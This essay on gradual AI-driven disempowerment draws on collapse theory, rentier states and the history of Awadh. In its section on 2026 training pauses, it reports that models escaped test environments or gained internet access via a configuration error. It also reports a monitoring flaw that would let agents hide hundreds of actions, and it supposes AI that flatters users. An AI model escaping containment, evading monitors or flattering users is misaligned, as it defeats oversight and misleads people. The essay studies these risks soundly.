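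In *Towards a rigorous understanding of societal responses to climate change*, Dagomar Degroot and colleagues (2021) reviewed research on how societies coped with natural changes in climate. They found about three-quarters of recent studies of two cold periods emphasised disaster, while about a tenth focused on resilience. They also criticised researchers for assuming that when a hemisphere cooled, every place in it did too, and for inferring that climate caused a crisis because the two happened at about the same time.

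Degroot and colleagues used their own case studies to describe five ways in which people got through a worse climate. Some took advantage of new conditions, used sources of energy that the weather affected less, or drew on trade and empire for supplies. Others changed their institutions, moved away or transformed their way of life. But they chose these cases to show how people survived, so we cannot tell from them how often people failed. Diamond's collection has the opposite problem, because he chose his cases to explain collapse. Only studies that include every society in a region or period, whatever happened to it, can estimate how common collapse was.

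## Which of these failures AI-driven disempowerment would repeat

Gradual disempowerment has not happened, so researchers cannot check it against archaeological or historical records. They can still examine the argument for it and watch how companies and governments respond as AI advances.

### The argument, step by step

People influence institutions deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but Kulveit and colleagues think institutions serve people in large part because they cannot run without them. For more than a century, about 60 per cent of American GDP has gone to paying for labour. Consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending, mostly with money they earned by working. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, who can refuse to cooperate, and many states built schools and widened the vote partly because they needed skilled workers and willing soldiers.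 Harmful beliefs were also limited, because a belief that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them.

The argument then runs as follows:

1. AI becomes cheaper or better than people at most work, including making decisions.
2. Companies, governments and audiences switch to it, because those that hold back fall behind.
3. Institutions need people less, so they have less reason to serve them, and people's votes and purchases also carry less weight.
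4. Losses in one area cause losses in the others. A company that has replaced its staff with AI can spend the profits on lobbying and advertising, which makes it easier to replace more staff.
5. Eventually people control too few resources to change course, and perhaps too few to feed themselves.

None of these steps requires an AI system to seek power or disobey its owner. The third step is hard to test because no modern society has run without relying on its people, although states funded by oil revenue come closest.

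Critics mostly attack the fifth step. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a reply on a forum about AI safety, accepts that wages may disappear but points out that the income would still go to the owners of capital, who are people. If AI systems somehow earned money of their own, governments could tax it. On this view, the likely result is a small group of owners and officials with enormous power. The reply offers a guess that, if AI does what its makers intend, the disempowerment of everyone is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals.

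A commenter, evidently Kulveit, replied that owning something in name is different from controlling it. British officials have collected customs for the Crown since about the thirteenth century. Medieval kings had a large say in the rates and could spend the money, but the present king has practically none of this power. Another commenter objected that kings did not lose it gradually and unnoticed. Parliament fought Charles I and executed him, and James II lost his throne when he defied it. The monarchy shows that a title can outlast the power behind it, but it is a poor example of people losing power without noticing.

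The dispute makes little difference to most people, because someone who owns no shares loses influence whether it passes to AI systems or to a few thousand shareholders.

### Anticipating: the warnings are public

People have warned publicly for years about machines that could do most of a society's work, so although no society has experience of them, that is not a good excuse for failing to anticipate the consequences. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, asked AI laboratories in an open letter to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute also asked whether people should automate all jobs, including the fulfilling ones, and risk losing control of their civilisation. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, but no leading laboratory announced a pause. In 2025 *Position*, a version of the gradual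 disempowerment argument, appeared at ICML, one of the largest machine-learning conferences.

The American foresters of 1910 had also heard the warning about fuel, but from outsiders they distrusted. Some of the people in charge of AI give the warnings themselves. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called in November 2026 for federal law to control the pace of AI development. A few hours later the leaders of OpenAI, its main American rival, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans an AI system could become.

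The remaining failure at this stage is false analogy. Many people expect AI to create as many jobs as it destroys, because earlier machines did. Their evidence is good. The economist David Autor and colleagues found that about 60 per cent of American workers in 2018 were in occupations that had not existed in 1940. The theory of comparative advantage also gives economists a reason to expect that people will keep working.

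Suppose an hour of computer time can produce ten units of research or two of bookkeeping, while a person can do one unit of bookkeeping an hour and no research. The computer is better at both, but each hour it spends on bookkeeping means ten fewer units of research. So as long as computer time is scarce, it makes sense to leave the bookkeeping to people.

This guarantees people something to do, but not a living wage. The computer can do a person's hour of bookkeeping in half an hour, so nobody will pay the person more than half an hour of computer time costs. If computer time costs $100 an hour, the highest possible wage is $50 an hour. If companies build so many data centres that the price falls to $2, the highest possible wage falls to $1. The disagreement is therefore largely about how scarce computing power will remain and how much work people will want other people to do even when a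 machine could do it.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the analogy fails because earlier machines took over narrow tasks. A calculator does arithmetic, but someone still has to know which sum to do. AI can increasingly do both, so it may also take the job that a displaced worker would have moved to. The economist Wassily Leontief made a similar point by comparing workers to horses. The United States still had more than 21 million horses and mules in 1900, after decades of railway building, but only about 3 million in 1960, when engines could do nearly everything a horse could. The comparison is imperfect because people, unlike horses, can vote, own shares and retrain.

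In a simple model from the same paper, AI takes over every task within a fixed period. Wages rise at first, then collapse before the last task is automated. If the world works like this, experience would keep supporting the belief that new jobs will always come until shortly before that belief failed, and might not correct it in time.

Diamond's first failure, not anticipating the problem, is the least likely to recur. The Norse farmers in Iceland could not have known how their soil would behave once they cleared the land. People who rely on the history of automation to predict AI's effects can read the objections to doing so, and a government can prepare for mass unemployment without deciding who is right.

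### Perceiving: growth can hide a loss of influence

A trend is harder to see when something else makes life better at the same time. For example, a hypothetical economy might grow by 10 per cent a year because of AI while labour's share of income falls steadily from 60 to 10 per cent over 20 years.

| Year | Size of the economy | Labour's share | Total labour income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 60% | 60 |
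| 5 | 161 | 47.5% | 76 |
| 10 | 259 | 35% | 91 |
| 14 | 380 | 25% | 95 |
| 20 | 673 | 10% | 67 |

Workers' total income rises for about 14 years. By the time it starts to fall, their share of the economy has already shrunk by more than half. Even in year 20, they earn slightly more than at the start. A worker who judges by her pay would see nothing wrong for most of this period.

The masking depends on fast growth. If the same economy grew by 2 per cent a year, labour income would start to fall immediately and would drop by three-quarters in 20 years, and everybody would notice. Disempowerment would therefore be easier to detect if AI replaced workers without making the economy much larger.

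Statisticians would notice in either case, because they already publish labour's share of income, and a fall of 2.5 percentage points a year would stand out within a few years. But income is only one kind of influence. A company that uses AI to draft letters and one that lets AI choose its suppliers may look the same in official figures. Kulveit and colleagues suggest counting AI's share of economic output separately from labour and capital, and tracking the proportion of major company decisions that AI makes and how much money it spends without supervision. For politics, they suggest tracking the complexity of laws as a rough guide to whether citizens can still understand them. They admit that many of these systems have no outside standard to measure against. The US Forest Service's records had the same gap, since they left out the fuel on the ground.

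The available figures show rapid change inside one AI company and slower change in the wider economy. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that AI "led" 26 per cent of its research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026 that the share of American firms using AI had risen from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months. Someone inside an AI laboratory and someone running a hardware shop could therefore reach opposite conclusions about how fast AI is changing things.

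Measuring what AI can do is also becoming harder. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, estimates how long a task a model can complete half the time, based on the time a skilled person would need. In May 2026 it put an early version of one Anthropic model at 16 hours or more, and warned that its current tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. Extending the range requires longer tasks, which take more time to design and check.

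A faster trend becomes visible sooner, but more has changed by then. METR found that the length of tasks AI models can handle doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, and the UK's AI Security Institute estimated in May 2026 that it was doubling in little more than four months. An observer who is a year late would find models that can handle tasks about three times as long at the slower pace, and about seven times as long at the faster one.

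Creeping normalcy should hide AI's spread less well than it hides a warming climate, because AI is spreading faster. Moore and colleagues found that people who judge the weather only against recent years can miss a slow warming, but most adults can remember life before chatbots.

AI-driven disempowerment would only partly repeat the second failure Diamond describes. People can see that AI is becoming more capable, and they argue about it constantly. They are much less likely to see who or what makes the decisions in the companies and offices they deal with.

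### Acting: competition and voluntary promises

Societies facing AI-driven disempowerment seem most likely to repeat the failure to try, because of competition. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on close human oversight to be slower than their rivals and to lose business to them. Minimum wages, safety rules and payroll taxes apply to employees but mostly not to AI systems, which pushes employers towards AI. Governments fear that a rival state will get better armies and faster growth. Even before AI can do a job, students and employers don't want to invest in skills that a machine may soon have.

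This is a commons problem, in which each company can say that its own restraint would achieve nothing. Anthropic came close to saying so in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

The main collective effort in the United States is also voluntary. In September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The White House was considering whether to make it binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. The companies met officials again in December and set their first dates (CNA, 2026, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord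 on Thursday*). They agreed to have an internal team and an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, and minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. An independent committee of each company's board "will aim" to review compliance by the January date.

In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, most players broke such promises when the danger point was very uncertain. The AI companies are in a better position because there are only six of them, they deal with each other repeatedly, and auditors may expose a company that cheats. But the accord's first milestones are about keeping models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. None concerns how much work or how many decisions AI takes over, and nobody knows where the danger point for that would be.

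### Did the training pauses answer a slow trend?

Despite the competition, companies did stop training their models in 2026, three times in four months.

| When | Company | What it stopped | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Training of its most advanced models | An unreleased model had escaped its test environment |
| September | OpenAI | Training of its most capable models, for 11 days | A research model had gained limited internet access |
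| November to January | Anthropic | The first stage of training its next model, for at least six weeks | No incident; it wanted better security and alignment |

The first two pauses were responses to incidents. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI also moved resources towards safety work. In September a research model exploited a configuration error to get online. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company then barred internet access, tightened its security and set teams of AI agents to look for ways out. According to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found several, and training resumed on 1 October after OpenAI fixed them.

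Anthropic's delay is more interesting because nothing had gone wrong. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported on 30 November that the company had put off pre-training until at least January. Pre-training is the long, expensive stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. In an essay quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei says that Anthropic acted "proactively", to improve the model's alignment and the protection of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy. He adds that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a company leads by three months, a six-week delay uses up almost half its lead.

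This counts against the idea that competition makes restraint impossible, and it came nine months after the same company dropped its promise to pause. The sacrifice was limited, though. UA.News notes that smaller experiments continued, which would recover some of the lost time. Anthropic had also raised $81.3 billion by listing its shares eleven days before the announcement, so it could afford a delay better than most.

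But all three pauses dealt with dangers that could strike suddenly, such as a model breaking out of its test environment or a thief stealing a model. None was meant to slow the spread of AI into offices, newsrooms and ministries, and customers could keep replacing staff during the pauses with models already on sale. AI companies seem to respond quickly once something has gone wrong, as Dutch leaders did after the flood of 1953. Gradual disempowerment may never produce a sudden failure like that, because it could consist entirely of sales that satisfy the buyers.

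Amodei himself thinks voluntary steps are not enough, and wrote that "the only way to ensure widespread compliance is to enshrine it in law." His proposals include risk assessments before each round of training, compulsory testing and independent experts who work inside the companies. These would deal with the commons problem for dangerous models, but they too are aimed mainly at misuse and loss of control of AI, and a perfectly obedient AI could still take over most of a country's work.

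In that case the gains would go to a few people and the losses would be spread across many, and the owners of AI companies would be the last to feel the harm. So far, this looks like a repeat of the third failure.

### Solving: remedies that shift the burden

If people do act, the obvious remedy for lost wages is for the state to tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues call the problem with this a shifted burden, because it protects people from the economy by making them depend on the government.

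Suppose a household earns $50,000 a year today, pays $10,000 in tax and has $40,000 left to spend. If AI takes its jobs and the state pays it $40,000 a year instead, it can buy as much as before. But today the government would lose $10,000 a year if the household stopped working, whereas afterwards it would save $40,000 a year by stopping the payments. The household would lose a way to put pressure on the government and would depend on payments the government could threaten to withhold.

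Other remedies have the same problem. If the state controls AI-made news and entertainment to protect people from manipulation, it gains power over what they know when they vote. If a country gives voters more direct power over the state, whoever can manipulate the voters gains that power too. The more limits on AI use cost, the harder companies will work to get around them. If one country adopts strict limits on its own, it may grow more slowly than its rivals, and the strongest economies would then be those where people have the least say. Kulveit and colleagues therefore regard such limits mostly as stopgaps, and say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

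*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* proposes a way to give people an income that does not depend on a vote in parliament every year. The state would tax AI companies once, give everyone a sum of money, and require them to invest it and live on the returns. At a return of 5 per cent, an income of $30,000 a year takes $600,000 of capital. For about 267 million American adults, that comes to $160 trillion, nearly the total net worth of American households in 2025. The plan could work only after AI had made the country much richer, and by then people might have lost much of the influence needed to pass it.

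Kulveit's reply seems to be that property also depends on the state, which has to enforce it, so the state would still matter more than before. The forum writer answered that this is already true today, since a wage is worth little without courts and police. This is fair, but a worker who distrusts the government today can also withhold something it needs. Kulveit also doubted that ordinary investors could keep up with an economy changing so rapidly. Another commenter added that most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to invest in the leading AI companies. Anthropic's listing in November 2026 has since removed part of that obstacle.

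Checking what AI systems do raises a problem closer to Tainter's, because each layer of checking needs another layer to check it, as in his example of tax loopholes. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI decisions to become too complex for people to review without more AI. OpenAI already uses AI this way to some extent. It had AI agents test the safeguards that contain its AI agents, and they found real flaws. METR and another safety group, Redwood Research, separately found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness affecting its working safeguards, but according to The Straits Times the two groups had not verified this.

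The resemblance to Tainter's theory has a limit. In Rome, solutions failed because people could no longer afford them, but a country rich from AI could easily afford to feed its citizens and audit its AI systems. These remedies would require giving up influence instead of grain or silver, so Diamond's fourth failure would recur in a different form, if it recurred at all. Nobody has tried the remedies on the scale required, so the case against them rests on reasoning about incentives rather than a record of failures.

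### Would societies sit and watch?

Tainter found it strange that theories of resource depletion had societies sitting idle while they declined. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, makes a similar objection to Kulveit and colleagues' account of gradual disempowerment. He argues that it includes only feedback that makes matters worse and leaves out feedback that would slow the process. He says it treats people as onlookers, although people interpret what is happening to them, form movements and fight back.

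His main historical examples are the Luddites (English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812) and the farm labourers who destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. He sees the beginnings of similar resistance today in hunger strikes against AI companies, attempts to sabotage models by corrupting their training data, and the Hollywood writers' demand for rules on AI in 2023. The workers most exposed to AI include many skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than hand-loom weavers were.

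He also expects countries to diverge. The European Union has strong traditions of worker protection, the Chinese Communist Party can control how companies deploy AI, and the United States relies more on voluntary measures. A single worldwide slide into disempowerment is less likely if countries start from such different positions. The mere expectation of superhuman AI may also provoke a reaction strong enough to redirect its development, a point Jedlička calls the "social singularity". Amodei's delay, which came before any accident, might be a small example.

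The criticism is fair, though it overstates how passive people are in the original argument. Kulveit and colleagues devote a section to what people could do, and they discuss protest, though they fear that AI-equipped police could predict protests and break them up. Their account would still be stronger if they estimated how much resistance it would take to stop the process.

Jedlička's own examples give mixed evidence on whether resistance works. Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death in 1812 and sent thousands of soldiers against the Luddites, and the textile machines spread anyway. The authorities hanged 19 of the Swing rioters and transported hundreds more to Australia. Yet the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded that many farmers did not bring their threshing machines back, so the labourers partly succeeded. Farm labour was so cheap that the machines saved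 little money, which probably made them easy to give up. AI that saves a company a great deal of money would be harder to remove.

People also resisted in cases that ended badly. Supporters of light burning lost to the Forest Service for decades, and Castile's reformers lost to the town councillors. The existence of dissenters therefore doesn't show that they will prevail.

Jedlička warns against survivorship bias, or judging only by the societies that survived, and concedes that people may not be as lucky with machines smarter than they are. He also says that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest broke out with little warning, and that a failed revolt might keep the existing order in place for decades.

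### Does a gradual threat leave time?

The forum writer suggests leaving most of the work on a gradual loss of influence until it is under way, because people would then have years to study the problem and better AI to help them. The writer contrasts this with an attempt by an AI system or a small group of people to seize power, when it might be too late to respond once anyone noticed.

Some societies have recovered despite responding late. Japan's forests recovered even though large-scale planting began about a century after the government's warning. But the Japanese lords still had their guards, officials and land by then, whereas gradual disempowerment would take away people's means of responding while they waited. Hollywood's writers could strike for 148 days in 2023 and win limits on AI because the studios needed their scripts. The same strike would have less effect against a studio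 that no longer needed them.

The forum writer is also optimistic because few people would have to agree. A handful of governments and companies lead in AI, and their leaders could see their own influence slipping, ask an honest AI system for advice and make a deal. They would also interact repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier than in a single encounter.

The writer then argued the opposite case and found it more convincing than expected. In this scenario, there are 20 leading companies in several rival blocs, and hundreds of executives and officials have a say. None of them expects to die, and many adopt beliefs that make the handover look harmless or even admirable. Customers prefer AI that flatters them, so companies stop selling AI that gives unwelcome warnings. To trust an agreement, each country's AI would have to inspect the other's training data and code, but neither government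 would allow this until the foreign AI had itself been checked.

The writer still thought this outcome fairly unlikely, mainly because businesses need AI to be truthful on subjects where they can check its answers, and that honesty might carry over to other subjects. Researchers could test whether it does now, before anyone has to rely on the answer.

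## Where AI-driven disempowerment differs from collapse

If people gradually lost influence to AI systems, the result might look nothing like the end of Rome or of the Maya cities. A society that collapses becomes simpler, as markets close, officials go unpaid and specialists return to farming. In gradual disempowerment, government offices could stay open and the economy could keep growing while people had less and less say in how either worked.

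*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment as separate dangers. It defines permanent disempowerment as a lasting loss of meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course, with no realistic way to regain it. Handing work to AI does not meet this definition as long as people can still change the arrangement, so for any gradual loss of power, it matters when the loss became irreversible.

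Tainter's definition of collapse is based on the number of distinct roles in a society, so whether AI-driven disempowerment qualifies depends on whether roles filled by machines count. If AI took over most jobs within a few decades, the number of roles that people fill could fall from a million to a few thousand. Counted by those roles alone, this would be one of the greatest collapses in history, even if every factory and tax office kept running. But complexity might never have been higher if the roles that machines fill are included.

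### The limit that machine labour could remove

Kulveit and colleagues argue that past systems depended on people, so those that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed. Machine labour would remove that dependence, since a government could keep functioning after losing its farmers, taxpayers and soldiers.

They do not test the limit on particular cases, but some historical cases fit it well. Farmers in the late Roman Empire abandoned heavily taxed land, which cost the state revenue. In Petrograd in 1917, soldiers ordered to fire on crowds protesting bread shortages mutinied instead, and the tsar abdicated within days.

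Other cases suggest that the limit is loose. Government policy was a main cause of the Chinese famine of 1959–61, which killed tens of millions, yet the Communist Party stayed in power. North Korea's government survived a severe famine in the 1990s. Both governments kept the loyalty of their soldiers and officials. So the limit seems to protect the people whose cooperation rulers need at the time, who may not include starving farmers.

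Rulers who need people may force them to work, so being needed helps people mainly when they can leave, refuse or organise. Caribbean plantation owners depended on enslaved workers and treated them with extreme cruelty. After the Black Death, English landlords had to pay more because workers could leave for another employer. Landlords in much of eastern Europe were also short of labour, but over the following centuries they tied peasants to the land.

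### States that live on oil

A rentier state gets much of its income from outside payments, usually for oil, and so needs little tax from its citizens. The economist Hossein Mahdavy gave the term its modern meaning in a 1970 essay on Iran. He observed that such a government can grow without taxing its people, which leaves it freer to bribe or coerce its opponents. Kulveit and colleagues cite rentier states as an example of what happens when a government depends less on its citizens. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) summarises a similar argument by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, who call the danger the "intelligence curse". In their argument, every industry could come to resemble oil extraction if anyone with capital can produce wealth by renting AI workers.

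The political scientist Michael Ross has done much of the research on whether oil harms democracy. In *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (Ross, 2013), he concludes that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer. He cites a meta-analysis of 246 estimates from 29 studies, which found that oil had a negative effect on democracy. He also reports that no country with a high oil income had successfully become democratic since 1960.

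In a field experiment in Indonesia's Blora district, Laura Paler directly tested the link between taxes and accountability by comparing people's responses to government money from taxes and from a windfall. Only the tax condition led people to monitor their officials more.

*Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), by Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, challenged the idea that oil wealth makes countries less democratic. Haber and Menaldo argued that oil-rich countries might be undemocratic for other reasons, such as their history, and that comparing countries could not rule this out. So they followed each country through time, with data going back to 1800. Of 53 countries that relied on natural resources, only eight became less democratic as their resource income rose. Nineteen became more democratic, and 26 showed no clear pattern.

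*The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014) used the same data and reached a different conclusion. No country produced much oil before 1918, so the data from more than half of the period could not show oil's effects. Until the 1970s, foreign companies also took most of the profit. Governments then nationalised the industry or renegotiated their contracts, and by one estimate the governments' share of oil profits rose from 50 per cent in the early 1960s to 98 per cent in 1974.

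Andersen and Ross found that oil producers and other countries became democratic at almost the same rate between 1940 and 1980, but that after 1980 the other countries did so at more than twice the rate. They also pointed out that Haber and Menaldo had compared oil states only with their own pasts. The oil states did become more democratic after the mid-1970s, but countries without oil changed faster, so this comparison could miss oil's effect.

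The timing supports the rentier explanation, because oil began to hold back democracy at about the time governments started receiving the money. But the average effect was modest. In one of Andersen and Ross's models, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowered a country's democracy score by between one and five points out of 100 over five years, depending on the date they chose for the change. Andersen and Ross think this understates the effect on autocracies, because the model also includes democracies, where oil seems to do little harm.

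If oil money protects autocrats, they should weaken when it runs out. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) examines 36 countries whose production had peaked and then fallen for at least ten years. Ten years after the peak, 33 were more democratic. After 15 years, their democracy scores had risen by about nine percentage points relative to the trend among oil producers. Government revenue fell, protests for democracy increased and elections became more competitive.

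This is better evidence than a comparison of rich and poor oil states, because democracy scores had followed the general trend until the peak and then changed direction. Another event could still have coincided with the peak in some countries. The recovery was also incomplete. The producers that peaked after 1980 had been falling behind countries without oil, and after the peak they mostly stopped falling further behind.

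Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, accept that oil has political effects but argue that the curse is mostly confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. Latin American oil producers became democratic after the early 1980s, and Mexico and Indonesia did so around the end of the century. In a study of 100 developing countries, Bergougui and Murshed (2020) found signs of a curse when they did not account for existing pro-democratic institutions. Oil may therefore do more to preserve a country's existing government than to replace it with a worse one.

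Norway was an established democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it still is one. It saves most of its oil revenue in a public fund, spends only a small part of the fund each year and continues to tax its citizens heavily, so its government still needs taxpayers.

The Gulf monarchies are closer to what Kulveit and colleagues fear. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, foreigners make up close to nine-tenths of the population and do most of the work. The governments do not rely on their citizens' labour or income tax, yet they give citizens free health care and well-paid public jobs. Citizens have little power to object if these benefits are cut. Kuwait has had an elected parliament for most of the time since the 1960s, but in May 2024 the emir dissolved it and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years.

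Even an oil state needs some of its people. Smith and Waldner cite the sociologist Theda Skocpol, who attributed the Iranian revolution of 1979 to the Shah's lack of an alliance with any independent social class. He had enormous oil revenues, but in late 1978 striking oil workers cut production from about 6 million barrels a day to roughly 1.5 million. In February 1979 the army declared itself neutral, and his government fell. A ruler with machines to pump the oil and guard the palace would have been harder to remove.

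The oil evidence therefore probably understates how far AI could reduce a government's dependence on its people, since oil replaces only their taxes. It may also make recovery look easier than it would be, because oil production eventually declines and governments then have to turn back to their citizens for money, whereas AI systems do not run out in the same way.

### Would AI make complexity cheaper?

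A government that no longer needed its people might also escape the diminishing returns that Tainter describes. AI could process tax returns, plan harvests and route supplies with far less human labour. The invented example from the discussion of Tainter's curve shows how much this might help. In that example, complexity C brought a total benefit of 20C − C², and each unit of complexity cost 4 to maintain. Suppose AI halves that cost.

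| Complexity | Total benefit | Left over at a cost of 4 | Left over at a cost of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 96 | 64 | 80 |
| 9 | 99 | 63 | 81 |
| 15 | 75 | 15 | 45 |
| 18 | 36 | −36 | 0 |

At a complexity of 15, the society could not supply the 30 units that a war required. When administration uses fewer resources, the society has 45 units left over and can fight the war without simplifying. But the best level of complexity rises only from 8 to 9, because the total benefit still peaks at 10. AI has mostly allowed the society to maintain complexity that brings it no benefit.

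AI would move the peak only if it made each addition more useful. If the benefit were 20C − C²/2, the best level would be 16 even at the original cost of 4, and the society would have 128 left over. This might happen in medicine, for example, if AI could combine the findings of a hundred specialists whose reports no single doctor has time to read. Either way, AI uses electricity and chips, so it is not a new source of energy, as coal was.

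Lahlou (2025), in *Mitigating Societal Cognitive Overload in the Age of AI*, fears that AI will add complexity faster than people can handle it. He argues that institutions overloaded with information cannot regulate AI well, and that badly regulated AI then adds to the overload. He cites Tainter's warning about collapse but changes its meaning. Tainter was mainly concerned with the energy and labour that complexity requires, whereas Lahlou is concerned with attention and understanding. A society could have ample energy and labour to run a system that nobody in it understood.

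Lahlou draws on other people's research and does not measure whether overload is increasing. He thinks AI could help by filtering information, explaining decisions and organising public debate, provided its designers put these uses ahead of holding users' attention.

People already live with systems they cannot understand as a whole. The US government's Code of Federal Regulations runs to more than 180,000 pages. Reading it at 200 pages every working day would take over three and a half years, and the rules would change in the meantime. Citizens manage because lawyers and officials understand the parts that matter to them. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI could write and interpret laws too intricate for people to deal with without AI. In that case, there might be no human specialists who understand even a part of the law.

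Checking AI decisions raises a similar problem. If AI decides ten million benefit claims a year and an official can check 10,000, checking them all would take 1,000 officials. If the number of decisions doubled every year, checking them would take about a million officials after ten years.

But officials can estimate the error rate to within about three percentage points by checking a random sample of 1,000 decisions, however many claims there are. Sampling is much less effective at finding rare mistakes. An error that affects one claim in 100,000 would harm 100 people a year but would have only a 1 per cent chance of appearing in the sample. The officials must also be able to recognise a wrong decision.

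AI could therefore postpone collapse while weakening people's control. If AI made an expensive government cheap to run, that government could last much longer without serving its people any better.

### Awadh: a state that stayed rich and lost control

Awadh was a rich province on the Ganges plain in northern India. Its rulers, the nawabs, formally served the Mughal emperor but had governed almost independently since the 1720s. In 1764 the East India Company, a British trading company that had recently become the main power in Bengal, defeated the nawab Shuja-ud-Daula at the Battle of Buxar. Under a treaty the next year, he kept most of his territory but had to pay 5 million rupees and accept an alliance that required him to pay for any Company troops who came to help him.

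| Year | What changed |
|---|---|
| 1768 | The Company limits the nawab's army to 35,000 men |
| 1773 | The nawab agrees to pay 210,000 rupees a month for a Company brigade when he uses one |
| 1775 | His successor, Asaf-ud-Daula, agrees to 260,000 rupees a month and gives up Benares |
| 1798 | The Company installs Saadat Ali Khan, who agrees to pay 7.6 million rupees a year |
| 1801 | Saadat Ali Khan gives up about half of his territory instead of paying |
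| 1856 | The Company annexes the rest |

The land he gave up in 1801 brought in about 13.5 million rupees a year, nearly 1.8 times the payment it replaced.

The nawabs saw the danger. Shuja-ud-Daula began to rebuild his army soon after Buxar, so the Company limited its size. In 1779 Asaf-ud-Daula complained that the cost of the Company's troops was ruining his country and asked it to withdraw some of them, but Warren Hastings, the governor-general, refused. Twenty years later Richard Wellesley, the governor-general by then, pressed Saadat Ali Khan to disband much of his own army and accept more Company troops. Saadat Ali Khan offered to abdicate, but withdrew the offer when he learned that Wellesley intended to take over the government instead of letting the nawab's son succeed him.

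The nawabs of Awadh could not leave their arrangement with the East India Company because each concession made the next harder to refuse. Money they paid the Company could not fund an army of their own, so they became more dependent on the Company's soldiers. Those soldiers protected Awadh from its neighbours, but a nawab who broke the treaty would have had to fight them. By Sienicki and Sienicki's definition, Awadh's loss of control had probably become irreversible by 1801, when the Company's territory surrounded it on every side except the border with Nepal. In Diamond's terms, this was mostly a failure to solve the problem, and partly a result of military defeat.

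The court was wealthy for the next half-century. Its rulers had no wars of their own to pay for and lent the Company tens of millions of rupees. Lucknow, the capital, became one of the largest cities in India and a centre of Urdu poetry, music and dance. In 1819, with the Company's encouragement, the nawab took the title of king, although he had less power than the nawabs of the 1760s.

Thomas Munro, a Company administrator, argued in 1817 that bad Indian rulers had normally faced rebellion or conquest, but that under such alliances British troops protected them from both. A ruler therefore learned that he had "nothing to fear from the hatred of his subjects." Kulveit and colleagues make a very similar argument, with machines in place of foreign soldiers. The Company later justified annexing Awadh by accusing its king of misgovernment, although its own protection had removed one of the main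 pressures on him to govern well.

The king, Wajid Ali Shah, refused to sign away his kingdom in 1856 but ordered his troops not to resist. The next year, Awadh became one of the main centres of the Indian rebellion against the East India Company. The British recaptured Lucknow in March 1858.

The East India Company was a rival power that threatened force and wanted more land and revenue, whereas gradual AI-driven disempowerment would not require a rival with such aims. The nawabs also knew the date and terms of every concession, because they had signed the treaties. A government that relied on AI for its security, intelligence and administration could become just as dependent through hundreds of ordinary purchases, with no treaty to make the loss of control obvious.

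### Did the aristocrats lose anything that mattered?

Wajid Ali Shah lived comfortably in Calcutta on a British pension until he died in 1887. Some argue that people could lose power to AI in a similarly painless way, and compare humanity to Europe's aristocracies. Industrialisation moved influence from landowners to manufacturers, professionals and voters, and few people today regret that shift. Because an economy can grow, aristocrats did not have to become poorer for others to become richer. On this view, people could live on their savings and investments, as pensioners do now, in a world that AI mostly ran, and the law would protect them from anyone more powerful.

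Kulveit and colleagues accept part of this. They compare a possible human future to the situation of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which have better tools than ever for making and sharing their art but little influence in the countries around them. They say a similar outcome for human culture would not obviously be bad in itself, but they worry that people would be much less able to steer what happened next.

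Britain, where the change was mostly peaceful, offers mixed evidence. Landowners profited from early industrialisation through rents, coal and urban land, but they also dominated Parliament at the time. According to David Cannadine's *The Decline and Fall of the British Aristocracy* (1990), about 7,000 families still owned four-fifths of the land in the British Isles in the 1870s. Their position worsened as the vote spread. In 1894 Parliament introduced a new tax on inherited estates with a top rate of 8 per cent, which rose to 40 per cent by 1919. In 1911 the House of Lords lost its power to block most laws.

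Many aristocratic families sold land, though cheap imported grain had also cut their rents. Not all of them became poor, and Guy Shrubsole estimated in *Who Owns England?* (2019) that the aristocracy and gentry still owned about 30 per cent of England. But aristocrats prospered most while they could influence the laws that protected their wealth. Russian nobles, who lost power in the 1917 revolution, also lost their estates and often their lives.

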